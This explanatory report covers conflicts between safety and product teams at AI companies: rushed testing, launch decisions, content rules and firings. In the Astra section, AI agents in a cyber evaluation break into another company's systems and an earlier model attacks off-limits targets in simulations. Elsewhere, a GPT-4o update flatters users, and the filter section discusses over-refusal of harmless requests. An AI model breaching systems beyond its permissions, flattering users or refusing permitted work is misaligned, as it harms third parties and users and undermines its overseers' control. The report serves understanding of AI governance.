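# Conflicts between safety teams and product or capabilities teams inside AI companies

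## Who disagrees inside an AI company, and about what

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train large AI models and sell products based on them. Some of their employees make the models more capable, some turn them into products, and some try to keep them from causing harm. These groups work on the same models but often want different things, such as another month of tests, a narrower feature or a bigger share of the company's chips. Outsiders hear about these disputes mainly when somebody leaks, sues, quits or loses a job over one, so the public record is skewed toward the more dramatic ones.

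### Three kinds of team, four shared decisions

The researchers and engineers on a capabilities team make models more capable, mainly by training larger or better ones. Management expects each model to beat the last and to keep up with competitors. A product team turns a model into a chatbot, a coding assistant or some other service, and is responsible for launches, users and revenue. A safety team finds, measures or reduces harm through research, testing, policy or monitoring. The harms range from giving a distressed user bad advice to the "systemic" risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident.

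The teams have to agree on when to launch a model and on what a feature may do, and for whom. The launch date determines how long the safety team has for evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. According to press accounts, OpenAI's team had about a week for GPT-4o in 2024. The teams also compete for compute, the processing time on specialised chips used to train and run models, which is why OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20% of its compute to safety research drew so much attention. The company also has to choose which research to pursue.

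Product pressure also affects researchers who don't work on safety. People familiar with Meta told CNBC in 2025 that its product-focused GenAI group was drawing computing power and staff away from FAIR, the company's fundamental research lab. Meta replied that its commitment to FAIR "remains strong".

### One model from training to release

OpenAI's Astra is a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability of its time. The company prepared it for release in the summer of 2026 and published enough during that work to show where its safety teams work with its product and capabilities teams.

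Engineers turn a base model into a finished one through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for an earlier model, GPT-4o. Staff first tune the base model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves, so a disagreement between a safety researcher and a product manager can come down to how much weight a signal gets. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter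 or agree with users at the expense of truth or their own good.

With Astra, safety requirements extended to the training runs themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Although Astra was not involved, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back a large run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Under the new routine described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors send likely violations of critical security boundaries to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Product staff are not on that list, since there may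 be no product at this stage. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Employees may then use the model in-house before outsiders can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage, with close monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether the model acts as its developers intend. Internal use raises the question of whether a model too risky to sell is safe to keep using. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate at both companies over reserving future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

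Before launching a new version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI put it through automated tests of ability, hands-on sessions with experienced model designers, safety evaluations, and a trial on a small number of users. Only some of these checks could block a launch, and those dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. Results on deception or invented facts were used more to track progress. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch too, which gives the people who measure behaviour a power they didn't have before. For Astra, the main question was whether it had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to do so. A model can cross the threshold by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help.

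Safety staff advise executives, who make the final decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for the business, can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

OpenAI chose to release Astra with restrictions. A small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions first, and OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent link to cybersecurity. Presumably the product team hears from customers about these interruptions.

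### Why well-meaning colleagues disagree

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* discusses balancing capability development against risk mitigation, and mentions "hard tradeoffs". These are hard partly because everyone notices a delay immediately, while the benefits of reducing risk are harder to see. Help Net Security reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, meeting the tighter security standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that the expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work it covered.

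A company's accounts don't record the harms it averted. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but that is a belief about an event that did not happen. Simulations modelled on the incident provide firmer evidence. In these tests, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without those safeguards, went after off-limits targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These results still don't show how many real break-ins the better training will prevent, or what they would have cost.

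Colleagues with the same values can disagree about a launch because their risk estimates differ slightly. Suppose a month's delay costs $20 million (an invented figure) and the feared accident would cost $1 billion. The delay is worth it if it cuts the probability of the accident by more than 2 percentage points, since 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million. Someone who thinks the delay would cut the probability by 3 points will want to wait, while someone who thinks it would cut it by 1 point will want to launch. Because the launch happens only once, they will learn little from its outcome about who was right. If the company bears the cost of the delay and outsiders bear most of the cost of the accident, the company has a stronger financial reason to launch.

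More testing narrows the gap but doesn't close it. OpenAI's governance framework treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may draw out more. The company decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment". A safety researcher can therefore always give an honest reason for another test, and a product manager can just as honestly ask when the testing will be enough. OpenAI had to make a similar judgment about the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the formal evaluations and the user trial looked good. OpenAI relied on the users' response and launched the update. It began a full rollback three days after completing the rollout, and called the launch "the wrong call".

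Competition discourages companies from pausing, because a company that pauses alone falls behind while its rivals' models remain as risky as before. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to control them, but it rolled that commitment back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). An agreement among rivals would ease the problem, but the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together, two people told the New York Times in a report that The Irish Times carried in September 2026. The same report also points to Chinese competitors and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock-market listings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that month that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to two people who attended.

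Security against spies faces the same pressure. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

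### People on more than one side

An employee's team or rank is a poor guide to whether they will object. The testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update were model designers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worried publicly about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had raised much the same worry inside OpenAI before it fired them.

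Some jobs combine safety or security with research or product work. Mia Glaese is OpenAI's vice president of research and safety. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI says she wanted to keep outside groups from viewing its intellectual property. Korbak, who also worked on safety, argued that METR would get too little access. Thibault Sottiaux oversees product development and has taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. One of The Indian Express' sources said he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work in August 2026.

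The worried employees don't agree on a remedy either. Some of Mills' sources think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. Many of their colleagues may not be worried at all. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) judged that most seemed content under the new regime. They also held equity that stood to be worth millions of dollars.

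### Where the evidence comes from, and how it leans

Leaks are often the only evidence of a dispute still in progress. Mills drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources and printed both companies' replies. Having that many sources makes the account somewhat more credible, but readers cannot tell how many of them sat in the same meetings or repeated the same rumour. Alarmed employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones do.

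Witnesses in court testify under oath and face cross-examination, and internal emails sometimes accompany their testimony. But lawyers choose their questions to win the case, and witnesses may be recalling events from years before. Such testimony is also available only for companies that have been sued.

People who resign in public put their names to what they say, but they may have signed agreements that limit what they can disclose. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter about such agreements. Platformer found the accompanying allegations thin. One organiser's only specific complaint in the press was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The allegations may be thin because of confidentiality terms or because there was little to report,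 and outsiders can't tell which.

People who leave are more likely than those who stay to have lost the argument, to hold the strongest views, or to be able to afford to quit, so they are not a random sample of the staff. Still, they sometimes speak for colleagues who stay. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, an employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," though the members of a group chat are self-selected too.

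Companies and the employees they dismiss can disagree about the reasons for the dismissal. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang for breaking its policies on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three call those reasons pretexts. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Both sides have reputations to protect, and press interviews are not enough to establish which account is correct. Korbak also says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns. If he is right, there will be less evidence of future disputes.

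Most of the exact figures come from company reports, and the companies choose which ones to publish. An admission such as OpenAI's on sycophancy deserves more trust than a claim of success because it reflects badly on the company. But OpenAI writes that "we" had a decision to make and doesn't identify who argued for what. The published frameworks allow executives to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations but don't report how often they have done so.

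Academic interview studies can reveal everyday friction that doesn't make the news, because researchers ask staff at several companies similar questions and promise them anonymity. But the participants are volunteers, the studies often disguise the employers, and a finding can be out of date by the time it is published.

Disagreements that are settled quietly mostly don't appear in any of these sources. If a company delays a launch by a week because one tester asked, neither the company nor a reporter has much reason to record it, though such cases would be the best evidence that the internal process works. Outside assessors working within the company might catch some of them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that includes protocols for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes.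 The company still has some control over what assessors disclose. After an earlier pilot, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

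## Launch dates and the time left for safety testing

Testers need a finished or nearly finished model before they can say much about how it will behave. If executives have already chosen the launch date, the testers get whatever days remain after training. If training finishes a week late and the launch date doesn't move, they lose a week of testing. Delaying the launch would disappoint customers and partners, while nobody outside the company can see that testing was shortened.

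After testers run safety tests, someone has to read the results and check whether any alarming ones are real. If one is, engineers retrain the model or build a safeguard, and the testers start again on the changed version. Executives then need time to absorb the findings before they decide. Extra staff and computers speed up testing but help much less with reviewing results, fixing problems and making decisions, so a short schedule affects those steps most.

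### What a lost day costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 sessions and testers run 5,000 sessions a day. The probability that n sessions all go well is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Days of testing | Sessions | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once | Highest rate a clean result leaves open (95% confidence) |
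|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 78% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 39% | about 1 in 1,700 |

The last column is for testers who have seen nothing wrong. After one day of testing in which no problem appears, they still can't rule out a behaviour six times as common as the one in the example.

Each extra day of testing adds less than the one before. The second day raises the chance of a sighting from 39% to 63%, while the sixth raises it from 92% to 95%. A product manager therefore has a fair case for trimming the last day off a long test, but a poor one for halving a two-day test.

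The example also optimistically assumes that test sessions resemble real use and that testers recognise the behaviour whenever it occurs. If they miss it half the time, six days of testing provide only as much evidence as three. If they see it on the fifth day and engineers change the model, the testers need another six days without seeing it to be as confident in the new version as they had hoped to be in the old one. A company can finish all 30,000 sessions in one day by running six times as many at once, but it can't speed up the repair in the same way.

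### Google's Bard

Google's chatbot Bard had faults that were easy to find. When Google asked employees to try it before the launch in March 2023, one called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February, an employee had posted a message in an internal group asking the company not to launch, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it. These details come from Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which draws on internal documents and 18 current and former workers.

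The rush began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December, Google's leadership had declared a "code red". That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scores its products on several kinds of readiness. Child safety would still require 100%, she said, but 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias. Lowering the required score can speed up a release without reducing the number of days spent on testing.

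The New York Times covered the same weeks in an article that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Two people familiar with the review told the Times that two of Gennai's reviewers had recommended blocking Bard's release, and that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks.

Gennai disputes that description. She told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed further risks. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that senior leaders from product, research and business received the analysis and approved a limited launch with guardrails and disclaimers. In Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard*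 (2023), a Google representative said that users widely recognised how cautiously the company had released it.

Both sides accept that the reviewers had concerns and that Gennai changed their document before senior leaders received it. It is impossible to judge whether she softened it without seeing both versions. But by her own account, it was not the role of the reviewers assessing Bard's risks to say whether it should launch, and more time for testing would not have given them that role.

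Other Google employees thought the company had been too cautious. In 2020 it had judged an earlier chatbot, Meena, too risky to release, and one former employee told Bloomberg that engineers had struggled to get access to the company's best models. Some staff believed that Bard had passed enough checks and was safer than its competitors. Microsoft unveiled a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The next month Sam Schillace, a technology executive there, wrote in an internal email that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". He called it a fatal error to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told the Times that six years of work on AI ethics had let the company move "nimbly and thoughtfully".

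### GPT-4 in India

Months earlier, Microsoft had given some users access to GPT-4 before the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, had evaluated it. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 to examine powerful models before their first release or their use in another product.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, he said. He had heard that Microsoft never got the safety board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

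A 2026 New Yorker investigation, as summarised by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. It also reported that an OpenAI director learned of the test only informally, after a board meeting. After the investigation was published, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, contradicting the earlier denial.

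Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified about this in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned a charitable mission to enrich insiders, and his lawyers called Campbell as a witness on 7 May 2026, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said that the model itself posed no huge risk but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI.

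Campbell appeared for one side in a lawsuit, but Microsoft has confirmed that GPT-4 was used in India, so that claim no longer depends on her word or Kokotajlo's. The claim that the board did nothing afterwards still rests mainly on Kokotajlo's word. Microsoft also says that GPT-4 went through the joint review, which may well be true of a later release. The case is especially awkward for OpenAI's safety staff because Microsoft set the schedule. Even if they had kept every launch date at OpenAI flexible, they could still have found the model in use.

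### GPT-4o in a week

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, the first big model to go through the company's new Preparedness Framework, and its testers had about a week. In a July 2024 Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry through the tests for catastrophic risks, and that staff had complained. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party celebrating the product.

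A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the timing was "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. He had seen the problem coming in April and talked to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

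The fallback was sensible because it let the product team keep its launch date even if the newest version failed, which made it easier to report a bad result honestly. But it depended on someone understanding the results before launch day, and the schedule was tightest at that stage. The preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Money and rehearsals had made the tests faster but had not given the advisers more time to think.

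OpenAI also launched GPT-4o without the voice function it had shown, holding it back for more safety tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the function was expected in the autumn. Leaving out a feature lets a company keep its launch date without rushing every test, though it will annoy customers who expected that feature.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said that the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch was stressful and promised more time in future. The preparedness representative said the team told itself afterwards not to do it again. So the company and its critics agree that the week was tight but disagree about whether it was enough. The critics had expected GPT-4o to pass, and their complaint resembles Campbell's about India. If a company rushes the process for a model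 that everyone thinks is safe, its staff have little reason to expect it to take longer over one that worries them.

Other launches may have been rushed too. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned from OpenAI that February, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

### Shorter tests in 2025, weaker monitoring in 2026

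After Held promised more time, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models from months to days. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

Automated testing can make up for some of the lost time. In the example above, software that runs 30,000 sessions overnight does six days of the testers' work. But automated tests check for behaviours that somebody thought of in advance. A person with a few months and no script may find something that isn't on the list, and a shorter schedule removes that chance however many sessions the software runs. Outside testers probably lose the most, because they have to learn how a model works before they can test it in inventive ways.

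Outsiders also had less information that spring. Fortune reported that OpenAI published a safety report with its o3 and o4-mini models but did not plan a technical report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI dropped persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people into harmful acts or false beliefs, from the risks it would assess before release. An AI governance expert criticised Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model and its tests, as meagre and worrisome. Readers can't tell whether a report is thin because little testing was done, because the team tested properly but had no time to write it up, or because the company chose to disclose less.

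By 2026 some OpenAI employees were complaining about the safety of the tests themselves. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report from that autumn, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say no extra security followed. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

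The Times saw messages in which the employees raised their worries. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said that OpenAI takes security reports seriously, has internal channels for safety concerns, and recognises "a need to move faster" on security. He added that the company had slowed some AI development.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal-only research model running under reduced safeguards. Such a model has no public launch date, so the order of events alone doesn't show that the release schedule caused the break-in. The employees' account suggests that release pressure may still have shaped the whole testing operation, including its staffing and monitoring, but it doesn't establish that an extra month would have prevented this escape.

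Other staff say the habit of rushing began earlier. Five people familiar with OpenAI's security told The Indian Express that employees were already raising concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about these concerns.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. When he resigned in October 2026, he wrote in an Atlantic essay that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's testimony carries weight because he saw so many launches, but the published quotations don't include how many days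 of testing any of them had.

### What a company learns by releasing early

Many product people think a long test is the wrong goal. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, argued in February 2023 that nobody can build a perfect product in a laboratory and that "you have to get it out and test it with people". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him as an example of the testing "in the wild" that it criticises, but he has a point. On a service with a million sessions a day, users of the model in the example will get through 30,000 sessions in about 43 minutes. They will also ask for things no tester would think of.

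But the service then produces the harmful behaviour about 100 times a day until somebody notices and fixes it. A company can reduce the number of occurrences by releasing in stages. If the first group of users generates 30,000 sessions, the company has the same 95% chance of seeing the behaviour and can expect it to occur about three times.

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. In 2025 it defended the practice by contrasting it with its caution in 2019 over GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back. It said it had expected a sudden leap to human-level AI and had treated a weak system with outsized caution as practice. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who was involved in the GPT-2 release, disputed this account. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which made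 it an early case of iterative deployment. If he is right, caution and learning from users are compatible, and the practical dispute is over how long to wait between steps and what would stop the next one.

Bing's chatbot shows how the argument can work and how companies can misuse it. Soon after the release in February 2023, Microsoft limited the number of replies per session, then slowly relaxed the limit as engineers refined the model. Roach describes these changes in Digital Trends, but also notes that OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft about the chatbot beforehand, and judges that the warnings "held water". OpenAI had apparently anticipated at least some of the problems before the release exposed them. An earlier small-scale trial in India had also produced reports of odd behaviour that, by Kokotajlo's account, led to no action. A trial on users is worth its risks only if someone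 reviews the results and has the authority to stop it.

Users also have to notice the harm. A wrong date in a history essay annoys someone, who complains, and the company fixes it without much trouble. Flattery is harder to catch because people enjoy it. The user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update missed the problem, and a larger trial with the same ratings might only have made OpenAI more confident. A user may follow faulty medical or diving advice and be seriously harmed before anyone reports it, so companies should look for such errors before launch, even though a release would expose them sooner.

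The argument fails for severe and irreversible harms. On average, a company learns of a rare fault after it has occurred once, which is too late if that occurrence is a successful attack on a power grid. Robinson objects to trial and error for this reason. In the passage quoted in Tom’s Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he compares OpenAI unfavourably with nuclear power and aviation and argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI's approach begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". OpenAI told Mint that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch problem behaviour earlier in training.

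Aviation and nuclear engineering learned much of what they know from disasters, as Tom's Hardware points out, so they are poor examples of getting everything right before deployment. But after a plane crash, other people are still alive to investigate it and redesign the plane. Robinson's argument depends on how likely one thinks it is that an AI accident would be too large to recover from, and colleagues at the same company disagree widely about that.

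Some harm also happens before any release, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, responded by calling for more visibility into how AI companies use their models internally, beyond the tests they run before releasing products. Postponing a launch doesn't reduce this risk if employees keep running the model in the meantime. Safety staff would need time to check the model before its first internal use, when there may be no public launch date to argue over.

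## Disputes over loosening rules on sexual and other sensitive content

Unlike disputes over launch dates, disputes over content rules can continue after launch, because a company can change what its chatbot may discuss at any time. Product staff can ask for looser rules whenever users complain or a rival allows more, and policy and safety staff can ask for tighter ones after a scandal. The best-documented disputes have been about sexual content, at OpenAI, Meta and xAI. At each company, the chief executive appears to have wanted looser rules than some of the staff responsible for preventing harm did.

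### How a rule becomes a refusal

Policy staff usually start with a written rule. Meta's chatbot rules, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages when Reuters reviewed them in 2025. Employees and contractors used them to decide which answers to treat as acceptable while building and training the chatbots, according to the Reuters report carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules rely heavily on examples because a general principle leaves staff to guess about thousands of borderline requests. For instance, if a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift covering herself with her hands, Meta's software could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

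Researchers then build the rule into the model during post-training, using sample answers and reward signals. This training is hard to undo. OpenAI had trouble training an erotic version of ChatGPT on sexual content because it had previously trained its models to avoid such conversations, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

Engineers also build filters, which are separate programs that check what users ask for and what the model produces. A filter typically gives each item a score, and someone has to choose how high the score must be before the filter acts. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a filter that scores images for signs of child sexual abuse, to help human reviewers. ChatGPT users who try to create such material will see a warning and lose access to their accounts for 24 hours, and OpenAI permanently bans repeat offenders,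 according to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* in The Indian Express.

An age check determines which set of rules a user gets. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. This version has tighter limits on explicit sexual content, violence and self-harm, and OpenAI doesn't allow it to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*).

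Responsibilities vary by company, but typically policy staff write the rules, researchers train the model, and engineers maintain the filters. The product team has a large influence on where the age check appears and how much it inconveniences users. A policy manager may therefore agree to allow erotica for adults on the assumption that the age check works, while the people building the check have a launch date to meet. If the check is poor, children get the adult rules even if the written policy excludes them.

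### The case for fewer refusals

Google co-founder Sergey Brin complained in early 2025 that the company's AI products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", a punt being an answer that dodges the question. In a memo to Google's AI staff, he told them to "trust our users" and to stop "building nanny products", according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*. He was mainly urging them to work longer and faster in a race to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and he treated the filters as another thing slowing Google down. The passages that the press quoted don't mention sexual content.

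Even an accurate filter can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it will block 95 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless requests for each harmful one. The harmless requests might come from a novelist writing a love scene, a nurse with a question about sexual health, or someone trying to describe abuse they suffered. A safety team that counts only the harmful requests that get through won't notice these mistakes, but the product team will hear about some of them from users.

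Engineers can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. In early tests with partners, OpenAI's new image filter flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, so an image it flagged was about twice as likely to be abusive (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 is better than its predecessor at resisting attempts to get around its safety training and at avoiding unnecessary refusals, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. If these claims hold up outside the company, some disputes over loosening a rule are about whether anyone will pay for a better filter. A better filter doesn't help when staff disagree about whether the company should refuse a request that the filter has classified correctly.

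The argument from autonomy applies to those requests. In most countries an adult can buy an erotic novel without explaining why, and a company that won't let its chatbot write one is imposing its own taste on its customers. Critics of this argument can reply that a chatbot, unlike a novel, can remember its users, answer them and adapt to their moods, so it is more likely to become a substitute for a partner. That difference is real, but gambling and drinking also harm some people, and societies let adults do both, relying mostly on age limits and warnings.

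Autonomy is a much weaker argument when someone else bears the harm. It doesn't justify making a sexual image of a real woman without her consent or giving children the same access as adults. Elgan considers the teen version of ChatGPT an admission that OpenAI could switch off harmful features for everyone and chooses not to. But a company that respects adults' choices would also have different rules for adults and teenagers, so the teen version doesn't prove cynicism. How defensible the arrangement is depends a lot on how well the company can tell adults from teenagers.

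### OpenAI's adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions. The company would let users make it friendlier or more human-like and let "verified adults" have erotic conversations with it, according to The American Bazaar. Altman said this "adult mode" would not make ChatGPT a pornography generator. OpenAI planned to release the mode in the first quarter of 2026, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*.

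Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan. Unnamed sources said she was worried that users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot and that the safeguards would not keep minors out. She also questioned whether OpenAI could reliably block child-exploitation material, according to Artificial Intelligence Newswire, a newsletter. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that a council advising OpenAI on wellbeing and AI unanimously opposed the feature, and that one member warned the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

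OpenAI fired Beiermeister in January 2026 after she took a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. According to TechSpot, a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, and OpenAI gave that as its reason for firing her. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her work and said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised while working at the company", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'*.

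The order of events doesn't show why OpenAI fired her. Someone in charge of product policy raises objections as part of the job, so almost any dismissal from that role will follow one. But a company that fired someone for being a critic would be unlikely to say so. Outsiders would need to see the complaint and how OpenAI investigated it, and companies rarely publish such records. Her dismissal could make colleagues more careful about objecting even if it had nothing to do with adult mode.

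Opposition continued after she was fired. In March, OpenAI first delayed adult mode to focus on more important work, then late in the month confirmed to the Financial Times that the project was on hold indefinitely. The company said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. The Decoder reports that staff had discussed dropping the project altogether. In September the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT was restricting requests for erotica, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

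The age check was one of the project's practical problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases and that ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. If that rate applied to all of them, the system would class about 12 million minors as adults, though many of them would never ask for erotica.

OpenAI could make the check stricter, but that would misclassify more adults as minors. Suppose that halving the number of misclassified minors, from 12 million to 6 million, meant misclassifying another 3% of a billion adult users (the 3% and the billion are invented). Those 30 million adults would have to prove their age or accept the teenage version. A product manager would have to answer for annoying those customers, and someone in Beiermeister's job for the 6 million minors still misclassified as adults.

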